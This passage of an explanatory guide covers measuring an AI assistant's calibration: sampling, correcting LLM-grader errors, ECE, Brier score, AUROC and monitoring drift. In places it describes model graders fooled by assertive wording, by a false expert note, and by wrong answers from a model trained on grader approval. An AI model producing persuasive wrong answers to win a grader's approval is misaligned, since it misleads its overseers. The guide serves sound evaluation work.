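Suppose customers check 90% of hedged answers and 10% of plain ones, roughly as those people did, and take the earlier example of an assistant with 75% accuracy, scaled up to 1,000 answers:

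| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers customers check |
|---|---|---|
| Old template: 500 hedged answers | 200 | 180 |
| Old template: 500 plain answers | 50 | 5 |
| New template: 1,000 plain answers | 250 | 25 |

The assistant makes 250 mistakes in both cases, but the number that customers could report falls from 185 to 25. Real customers probably check far fewer answers than people in an experiment, but complaints will still fall if customers check hedged answers more often than plain ones. The travel company's customers had also complained that the old answers sounded evasive, and those complaints would stop too. A manager could easily mistake the drop in complaints for proof that the edit had improved accuracy.

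Complaints are still a good way to find individual mistakes. They just can't tell the company what share of its answers are wrong.

### Sampling the traffic

A random sample gives every answer the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone complained about it. The share of correct answers in the sample therefore estimates accuracy for all the traffic.

Random sampling may include few answers of the kind that could do the most harm, such as visa advice. The company can mark more of these, as long as it records each answer's chance of selection and gives each marked answer a weight of 1 divided by that chance. Suppose it marks 200 visa answers and 200 others in a week:

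| | Answers that week | Marked | Correct | Weight of each marked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa questions | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 5 |
| Other questions | 9,000 | 200 | 180 | 45 |

In the marked sample, 300 of 400 answers are correct, or 75%. But visa questions make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting the answers to match the traffic gives an accuracy of (120 × 5 + 180 × 45) / 10,000, or 87%. The company needs to weight mean confidence the same way, or it will be comparing confidence and accuracy on two different mixes of questions.

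Feng and colleagues used this method to test a new grader on 998 answers. They had people check all 167 answers where its grade differed from that of at least one of three other model graders, plus 233 chosen at random from the remaining 831. Each of the 233 therefore represented about 3.6 of the 831.

Weighting the audited answers can't correct for answers that had no chance of being selected. For example, if a company audits only low-confidence answers, it will never see the confident mistakes that make an assistant overconfident.

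### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. The scorer that failed on Karmakar and Chatterjee's step-by-step template had very low sensitivity.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model grader's marks with human marks on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

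| | Humans: correct | Humans: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but it estimated accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%. Its sensitivity was 61.2 / 72.0, or 0.85, and its specificity was 27.1 / 28.0, or 0.97. It was too strict, often rejecting answers that were accurate but lacked detail.

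*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, it starts from the two kinds of answer that a grader marks as correct, those that are correct and those that are wrong:

observed accuracy = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

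Solving for true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (observed accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the legal answers, this is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.850 + 0.968 − 1), which returns the human figure of 0.72.

The correction needs accurate values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and a template edit may change them. Suppose the travel assistant's true accuracy is 0.72 both before and after an edit. The grader's sensitivity stays at 0.95, but its specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because it accepts more wrong answers when they sound assertive.

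| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers marked correct | 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684 | 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684 |
| Wrong answers marked correct | 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084 | 0.40 × 0.28 = 0.112 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.768 | 0.796 |
| Corrected with each template's own rates | 0.468 / 0.65 = 0.72 | 0.396 / 0.55 = 0.72 |
| Corrected with the old template's rates | 0.72 | 0.496 / 0.65 = 0.763 |

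Observed accuracy rises by 2.8 points even though nothing has improved. If mean confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.82, the true gap would be +0.10, but the gap calculated from the raw marks would be only about +0.02. Correcting both accuracy figures with the old rates increases the false improvement from 2.8 points to 4.3.

The correction magnifies the error because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that marks at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the error larger. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw marks from the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind. The grader's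 J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false result but left a margin of error too wide for a useful comparison. Another method, PPI++, correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points. It starts with accuracy on human-marked answers, then adds part of the difference between the grader's pass rate on all answers and its pass rate on the human-marked ones. The adjustment shrinks as the grader gets worse, so a poor grader harms the estimate less.

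Fiedler compared models, but two templates can cause the same problem if the grader reacts to their wording. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers, and acknowledges that this assumes constant error rates. A team that has just changed how its answers sound has reason to doubt that assumption, because the grader may react to the new wording.

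No formula can correct for a grader that misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that handle transactions for real users, using a model grader that recognised about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch, the grader reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When observed accuracy is 100%, the corrected figure is still 100% or higher.

### Whether graders favour confident wording

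*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) is the closest test of what happens when a template removes hedges. Its researchers added hedges or expressions of certainty to answers with known marks, without changing the claims, and had five model graders mark them against reference answers. The table shows two graders' results on answers from GPT-4. The last column applies their error rates to an assistant with a true accuracy of 72%.

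| Grader and wording | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed accuracy at a true 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hedged | 73.7% | 88.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 92.7% | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo, hedged | 88.5% | 88.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo, plain | 86.5% | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Removing a hedge from every answer would appear to raise accuracy by more than 15 points with GPT-4o as the grader, but lower it by about 2 with GPT-4-turbo. The size of GPT-4o's bias also depended on the answers being graded. For answers from Bing's chatbot, the apparent rise would be about 6 points. Most of GPT-4o's bias came from rejecting correct answers that were hedged. It graded answers with expressions of certainty, such as "I am confident that", no more favorably than plainly worded ones.

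Hedging had almost no effect on people marking a sample of the same answers. They judged 87.3% of the plain answers correctly and 87.0% of the hedged ones. But they had reference answers, and readers without them may be easier to persuade.

More recent studies mostly find that models judging answers favor confident wording, but to very different degrees. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one sounded more assertive and the better one less so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 5.9% of its originally correct choices, o4-mini 10.3%, and Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically for grading, 68.4%. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), all seven models scored hedged answers to job interview questions lower than confident ones, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. However, those scores measured the quality of a candidate's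 answer rather than its correctness, and some of the confident versions also contained more detail.

Other cues meant to impress a grader can backfire. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) added emotional language or a fabricated citation to one of two answers. When a grader's verdict changed, it moved away from the altered answer in 97% of cases for emotional language and 89% for citations. These results cover newer graders, but emotional language isn't the same as confident language, so they don't show that newer graders have stopped penalising hedges.

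Graders may disagree because they weight the same qualities differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 model graders to compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, including explicit uncertainty. Even when two graders preferred different responses, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons in the main analysis. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Replacing one grader with another could therefore change the penalty for a hedge, even if both recognise the hedge equally well.

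Length can have a similar effect, and telling a model to "answer directly" usually makes its answers shorter. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some graders preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral, so a company can't assume which length its own grader prefers.

### Making a grader less sensitive to wording

The simplest precaution is to hide the answer's wording from the grader. A program can extract the claim "1966" from the answer and give the grader only that claim, the question and the reference answer. Extraction can fail too, so people should check some of the results.

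The 2024 study of hedges tried different prompting methods, and none removed the judges' bias completely. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) instructs its judge to ignore style, length and tone, and to give a high score to appropriate uncertainty. Rewarding uncertainty makes sense for grading truthfulness but not accuracy, because an assistant could score well by answering "I don't know".

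Changing the order of the grader's steps can make a bigger difference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that cues of length and confidence could sway graders even when they were choosing between identical summaries. Graders became much less sensitive to irrelevant cues when they had to write down evidence from the source before scoring.

When there is no reference answer, a grader can solve the problem itself before judging the answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this on school maths problems. A grader accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when its prompt told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The wrong answers came from a model that had been trained on a grader's approval, so they were unusually convincing. The method also depends on the grader's ability, so it won't help with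 a visa rule the grader doesn't know.

To check factual answers, Feng and colleagues built a grader that searches for evidence using only the question, so the answer can't influence what it finds. The average of its error rates on correct and wrong answers was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best of eight other graders.

A grader with access to evidence can still be swayed by suggestion. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two graders confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, but the one that had also read a false note from a supposed expert marked the run as failed. A company should therefore keep information such as complaints and template versions out of the grader's input.

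Whatever design it chooses, the company can test the grader on a hedged and a plain version of a few hundred answers that have reliable human marks. If the grader's sensitivity or specificity differs between the versions, the company can't tell from the raw marks whether the new template changed accuracy.

### Detecting failure without labels

Teams can look for signs of failure without grading any answers. Naveed and colleagues explain that teams often use drift, a change in the inputs or predictions, as a substitute for measuring performance. But drift can be harmless, and checking for it would not detect the travel company's edit if customers asked the same questions and got the same claims in firmer language.

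Nguyen and colleagues propose a more selective method, D3M, which looks for disagreement among versions of a model. It works with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and has three steps:

1. Developers train the classifier so that its last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of just one.
2. They take repeated samples of ordinary inputs. For each sample, a program draws many versions of the model, counts how often each disagrees with the main prediction, and stores the highest rate.
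3. After deployment, the program does the same with new inputs. It raises an alarm if the highest rate is above, say, the 95th percentile of the stored rates.

If the inputs have not changed, this setting gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. Under certain assumptions, D3M also ignores input changes that don't harm accuracy. However, it doesn't estimate accuracy, so a company can't use its warnings to calculate a confidence gap. A chat assistant has no fixed list of answers, and a company that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain its last layer.

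The company could instead ask a second model the same questions. If two models give conflicting answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong. So if they conflict on 30% of such questions, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, and at least one model is wrong on at least 15% of them. Agreement is less informative because models can share mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, graders from three model families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent.

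The company also cannot use the assistant's own confidence to estimate accuracy, even though this would require no labels. The method would work only if the model were calibrated, meaning that its confidence and accuracy were equal on average, and that is what the company is trying to test. In the March and June example, estimated accuracy would rise along with confidence, and the estimated confidence gap would be zero in both months.

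Setting a confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 75% of the answers checked in March were correct, and 75% of all answers had confidence above 0.62. The company could use the share of answers above 0.62 to estimate accuracy. If a new template raises every confidence score by 0.1, more answers will pass the threshold and the estimate will rise, even if the answers make the same claims as before.

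A signal that the edit didn't affect, such as agreement among repeated samples, would avoid this error. But the company would still be assuming that a given level of agreement means the same accuracy as before, and it would need fresh labels to check that assumption.

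## Calculating the gap from a marked sample

The travel company now has two numbers for each answer in its sample: a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a mark of 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures of calibration need only these numbers. They also checked developers' reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures, so a company has to measure its model's calibration itself.

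The gap should be calculated only from answers that have both a stated confidence and a correctness mark. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had 19 language models label texts and state their confidence from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number on 55% of the items. They treated these as refusals to estimate and excluded the items from the calibration figures, but kept them for accuracy. For a confidence gap, such items have to be excluded from both averages so that confidence and accuracy are measured on the same answers.

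### One set of answers, three sets of scores

Suppose graders mark 1,000 of the assistant's answers and find 720 correct. The assistant gives exactly the same answers under three prompt templates, A, B and C, and only the confidence scores differ:

| Answers | Correct | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | Confidence in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 (90%) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 280 (70%) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
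| 200 | 80 (40%) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| All 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 0.72 on average | 0.90 on average | 0.90 on average |

The confidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0 for A and +0.18 for both B and C.

A reliability diagram shows the confidence levels at which the gap occurs. It groups answers with similar confidence and plots each group as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

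Template A's three points are on the diagonal. B's are at (0.95, 0.90), (0.90, 0.70) and (0.80, 0.40), which are 5, 20 and 40 percentage points below it. B's confidence is most inflated for the answers least likely to be correct. C has one point, at (0.90, 0.72).

The diagram should also show how many answers each point represents. Ibrahim and Zaki draw bigger points for bigger groups and omit groups of fewer than ten. B's lowest point represents 200 answers, so its accuracy of 40% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. With ten answers, the margin would be about 30 percentage points.

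### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

B's ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.18. C's ECE is also 0.18, because its only bin has a distance of 0.18. A's ECE is 0.

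ECE equals the gap for B and C because all their errors are in the same direction. When some answers are overconfident and others underconfident, ECE is larger than the gap. On the age-at-death questions, Michael and colleagues found that GPT-o3's mean confidence was 54.1% and its accuracy was 54.2%, so its gap was almost zero, but its ECE was 2.9 points.

Because ECE ignores the sign of the error, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had similar ECEs, at 6.3 and 8.5 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident by 4.2 points and GPT-4o was overconfident by 5.3. If a template edit moved an assistant from Claude Sonnet 4's figures to GPT-4o's, its ECE would rise by about 2 points, while its confidence gap would rise by 9.5.

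A low ECE can also come from uninformative scores. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to measure discrimination as well. A version D that was right 72% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 0.72 would have a gap and an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The Brier score

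The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the mark. An answer at 0.9 confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so C's score is (720 × 0.01 + 280 × 0.81) ÷ 1,000 = 0.234. A and B do better, with 0.168 and 0.217.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score only by stating the true probability for each answer. Version D, whose Brier score is 0.202, therefore can't match A.

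*EpiCaR* (2026) points out that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared distance from the diagonal. Resolution is the average squared difference between each confidence group's accuracy and overall accuracy. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it doesn't depend on the confidence scores.

| Version | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
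|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.168 |
| B | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.217 |
| C | 0.032 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| D (always 0.72) | 0 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.202 |

C is less miscalibrated than B on this measure, and its total is worse only because it has no resolution. D has a better total than B, even though B's scores help identify mistakes and D's don't. The total alone doesn't show whether calibration or resolution has changed. It also falls when accuracy rises from 72% to 80%, even if the confidence scores are no better, because uncertainty drops from 0.202 to 0.160.

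*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports a case close to version D. On 842 questions where the researchers had every signal, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The recalibrated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten test conditions, it never went above 0.5.

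Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable. On one task, Ibrahim and Zaki report a score of 1.160 for Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of labels. That is impossible under the definition above, since the squared error on one answer can't exceed 1. They seem to have added up the errors over all the labels for Jev but not for the language models.

### What B keeps and C loses

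*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC using a bet that, in a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win.

The example has 720 × 280 = 201,600 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. In A, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 120,000 pairs and ties in 57,600, so AUROC is (120,000 + 28,800) ÷ 201,600, or 0.74. B puts the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.74. In C, every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.50.

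| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence gap | 0 | +0.18 | +0.18 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.168 | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.202 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B and C have the same gap and the same ECE, and A and B have the same AUROC. A company that reports both the gap and AUROC can distinguish all four versions. ECE is still worth adding because it detects errors that cancel out in the gap.

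The order of the scores matters a great deal to someone with limited time for checking, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it depends only on that order. Suppose someone can check 200 of the 1,000 answers. In A or B, the 200 with the lowest confidence include 120 of the 280 mistakes. C's scores don't help in choosing which answers to check, and a random 200 would include about 56 mistakes.

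The point is stronger when an application uses a fixed threshold. If it sends every answer with confidence below 0.85 to a person, that person reviews 600 answers from A (240 of them mistakes), 200 from B (120 mistakes), and none from C. B's ranking is intact, but the threshold catches half as many mistakes as it did with A.

B's problem is also easier to reverse. A table that converts 0.95 to 0.90, 0.90 to 0.70 and 0.80 to 0.40 would turn B back into A. No table can do this for C, because all its scores are the same. The company could at best replace every 0.90 with 0.72, which gives version D.

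### How uncertain the gap is

The 1,000 answers are a sample, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different gap. To find the margin of error, take the difference between confidence and the mark for each answer. The mean of these differences is the gap, G, and the mean of their squares is the Brier score. Their variance is therefore

variance = Brier score − G²

For B, the variance is 0.217 − 0.18², or 0.185. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0136. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual 95% interval as 1.96 standard errors on either side, so B's gap is 0.18 ± 0.027. The margins for A and C are 0.025 and 0.028.

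Treating the errors in mean confidence and accuracy as independent gives the wrong margin of error for the gap. For A, the margin would be 0.030 instead of 0.025. Correct answers tend to have higher confidence in A, so a sample that happens to contain more of them raises both averages, and part of the chance variation cancels out in the gap.

Uneven sampling usually widens the interval. In the earlier visa example, weighted accuracy had a margin of 3.8 points, compared with 3.3 for a random sample of the same size, because half of the marked answers came from a tenth of the traffic.

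These formulas also assume that the answers are independent, but one customer may ask five questions about the same trip. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. If the travel company's questions were as closely related, B's gap would be 0.18 ± 0.08.

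A bootstrap is a simple way to allow for this. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of marking students' work, draws students at random with replacement, keeps each student's answers together, and recalculates the results, repeating the process 1,000 times. The travel company could do the same with customers and use the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps as its interval. The bootstrap also works for AUROC, which has no equally simple formula. For A and B, the margin would be about 0.03 if the answers were independent.

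These intervals don't account for the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly accepts 30 more answers than it wrongly rejects in a sample of 1,000, it lowers the measured gap by 0.03, which is more than the sampling margin. Marking more answers with the same grader won't remove that error.

### How many answers to mark

Before comparing two templates, a company should decide how small a change it needs to detect. For two independent samples, the number of marked answers needed per version is

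n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance₁ + variance₂) ÷ change²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real change of the chosen size four times out of five. With the variances of A and B, 0.168 and 0.185, the formula gives:

| Change in the gap | Marked answers per version |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 85 |
| 0.10 | 280 |
| 0.05 | 1,100 |
| 0.02 | 6,900 |

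Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many marked answers. The company could confirm a shift as big as the one from A to B in an afternoon. Confirming a shift of 0.02 is probably beyond its budget unless it runs both versions on the same questions, which usually requires fewer marked answers.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing language models, provides a similar calculation for accuracy. Detecting a fall from 72% to 67% would take about 1,300 answers per version.

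Even with 1,100 answers per version, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 0.035. A measured change of 0.03 would therefore be inconclusive, and the company shouldn't report it as "no change".

### How bins and small samples distort ECE

The example has so few confidence values that each can have its own bin. Token probabilities can take thousands of values, so someone has to choose the bins, usually 10 or 15 of equal width.

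Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have a confidence of 0.81, and 90% of them are correct. The other half have a confidence of 0.89, and 80% of them are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. If the company splits the bin at 0.85, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.09 in each half.

The choice of bins can have a large effect on real results. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, calculated GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU from the same answers using several binning rules. It was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. A team that changed its binning rule between two reports could halve its reported ECE without changing the assistant.

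In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, equal-mass bins had the opposite effect, raising Claude Sonnet 5's median ECE from 0.075 to 0.156. Repeated scores probably explain why the effect can go either way. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of exactly 95 for about 41% of its answers, so using ten equal-mass bins splits those answers among at least four bins. Splitting answers that share a score can only raise ECE, because chance differences between the parts count as error. But equal-mass bins also combine answers with different scores, which can lower ECE because their errors can cancel.

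When a model reports only a few confidence values, giving each value its own bin avoids both problems, provided each bin has enough answers. Michael and colleagues did this for a confidence of exactly 1.0.

Changing the binning rule usually affects comparisons between models or methods less than it affects the ECE values. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the ECE of one set of scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 under five binning rules, but two recalibrated versions had lower ECE every time, and in the same order. Close comparisons can still reverse, and sometimes so can comparisons that don't look close. Sonnet 5's median ECE was less than half of Jev's with equal-width bins, but slightly higher with equal-mass bins.

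Another problem is that small samples can inflate ECE. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and measured its ECE from 200 answers at a time, using 15 bins. The measured error was consistently large, although the true error was zero. By chance, accuracy in each bin is slightly above or below confidence, and ECE counts both as error.

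The same thing would happen to version A in a real sample. Although A is perfectly calibrated, its expected ECE would be about 0.04 with 200 marked answers and about 0.02 with 1,000. B's would be about 0.18 in either case, because its calibration errors are large enough that chance rarely changes their direction. A company with 200 answers per version would therefore see ECE rise by about 0.14 instead of 0.18. The confidence gap doesn't have this bias because positive and negative chance errors cancel on average.

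Roelofs and colleagues recommend two corrections to ECE. One estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The other uses equal-mass bins and adds more of them as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. When they used ECE to choose a recalibration method for each of ten image classifiers, the standard version led them to the best method for three classifiers, and the second correction did so for seven. Equal-mass bins may not have the same advantage for stated confidence, which has many more repeated values than an image classifier's scores.

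*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives limits on the bias in estimated ECE and finds the number of bins that minimises it. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted curve that predicts accuracy from confidence. For the ordinary form of ECE, the curve only has to show correctly whether accuracy is above or below confidence at each point, which is easier to learn from a small sample than the exact accuracy.

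### Splitting the results by task and difficulty

Suppose the 200 answers in the bottom row of the example are all about visas. The gap under B is then +0.40 for visa questions, with a margin of 0.07, and +0.125 for everything else. The overall figure of +0.18 greatly understates the gap for visa questions, where a wrong answer could make a customer miss a flight.

Ibrahim and Zaki found even wider differences between tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest median ECE of the models in their main comparison, at 0.066, but its ECE was 0.514 on a task of rating empathy in peer-support conversations. Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 78% of the items in that task, and only 38% of those labels were correct, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. The researchers had expected Jev to do badly on Indian English dialect, but it was better calibrated there than any other model in the main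 comparison. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on another.

A very large gap on one task may also come from how the answers were marked. A small model trained on the annotators' labels scored more than twice as high on empathy as any of the 19 language models, which may have applied a different standard from the annotators. A company that finds such a gap should check its marking rule before attributing the gap to the template.

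The hard-easy effect is a reason to split by difficulty too. Michael and colleagues used life tables to calculate the best possible score on the age-at-death questions, and defined difficulty by that score. A company has no such table, but it can sort questions by type, by the number of facts an answer needs, or by how often an older version got similar questions right.

Sample selection must not depend on the marks being analysed, because even a calibrated model looks overconfident on its own mistakes. For A, the gap on those mistakes would be 60 points.

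Every split also needs its own sample. Detecting a change of 0.05 in each of ten topics takes about 11,000 marked answers per version. Testing ten topics raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 40%, if the tests are independent. Chandrahas's library includes Holm's correction, which applies the strictest standard to the most striking result and relaxes it step by step for the others. When he applied it to a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions, three of the eight differences between adjacent models were no longer statistically significant.

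If the travel company divided 1,100 marked answers per version evenly among ten topics, it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.16 or more within a topic, even before any correction. It would do better to choose one or two topics, such as visas, in advance and mark extra answers on them.

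## Following confidence and accuracy over time

The travel company's marked sample gives the confidence gap for one set of answers in one period. The gap may be different a month later, even if the company has changed nothing. To detect a change, the company has to keep measuring confidence and accuracy together, and to distinguish real changes from chance variation in small samples.

### Calibration drift in medicine

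EuroSCORE is a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the gap grew from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so the model ranked patients by risk about as well as before. One likely reason for the growing gap is that better care saved more patients and made surgeons willing to operate on riskier ones.

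In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in a model of severe tooth loss. They trained it on a 2016 US health survey and left it unchanged until 2024. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, but calibration error grew from 0.7 points to 3.5. By 2024 the model predicted about 27% more cases than the survey found.

Calibration can worsen within months. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. For a system that predicts transfers to intensive care, the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months, while AUROC, which measures how well a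 system ranks cases, only fell from 0.82 to 0.81. Ranking can also worsen, as it did for an imaging system whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 over the whole period.

These studies measured discrimination, and AUROC can stay steady while the share of correct answers changes. They also describe fixed models in a changing world, but an assistant's confidence can jump suddenly when someone edits a template. The company needs to catch both changes in the world and changes to the assistant.

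### What to record for each answer

Most of the necessary information is easy to save when the assistant answers and hard to reconstruct later. A record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time of the answer | 3 June, 14:02 |
| Model provider, name and dated version | The exact version, not just the product name |
| Prompt template and chat template versions | 12 and 3 |
| Search index, tools and sampling settings | Index of 1 June, temperature 0.7 |
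| Task type | Visa |
| Confidence from the wording | 1.0 |
| Confidence from a separate request | 0.70 |
| Chance of selection for marking | 0.2 |
| Mark, with its date and the grader's version | Correct, 24 June, grader 5 |

The version fields matter because the assistant can change without any work by the company's engineers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a provider's new model or an updated set of documents can alter behaviour with no visible change in the application's code. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds tools, user feedback and refusal policies to the possible sources of change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 retook a radiology exam several months later and answered 25.5% of the questions differently. Some of those differences may be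 ordinary variation between samples, but separating that variation from a change in the model requires at least a version number.

An answer has no mark for correctness until someone checks it. The company should then record the mark under the date of the answer, because plotting marks by the date of checking would mix answers from before and after a release.

### The basic chart

The chart has two panels. The upper panel shows mean confidence and accuracy on the same scale from 0 to 1, since separate scales can make any two lines seem to converge or diverge. The lower panel shows the gap between them with its 95% interval and a line at zero. Vertical lines across both panels mark every release (any change to the model, templates, search index or tools). Each confidence signal needs its own chart.

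Suppose the company marks 200 answers a week and each mark takes about two weeks to arrive. At the end of week 5, the data behind the chart are:

| Week | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.02 ± 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | +0.02 ± 0.06 |
| 3 (new template) | 0.82 | 0.73 | +0.09 ± 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.82 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 5 | 0.83 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

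The company could see the jump in confidence by the end of week 3, but it had to wait until week 5 to learn that accuracy hadn't risen too. Hospitals wait even longer for some outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, the delay was one to three days for transfers to intensive care and two to eight weeks for confirmed diagnoses.

A jump in confidence at a release is therefore a reason to start an audit, but it is not yet evidence of overconfidence, because the new template might have improved the answers. Instead of waiting for the routine marks, the company can pay for quick expert checks on a random sample from each side of the release. For a rise of ten points, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 280 answers from each side.

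Complaints are a biased source of marks, and they may also arrive before other marks do. If the company plotted accuracy from these early complaints, the most recent weeks would tend to look worst. It's safer to leave a week blank until nearly all of its sampled answers have been marked.

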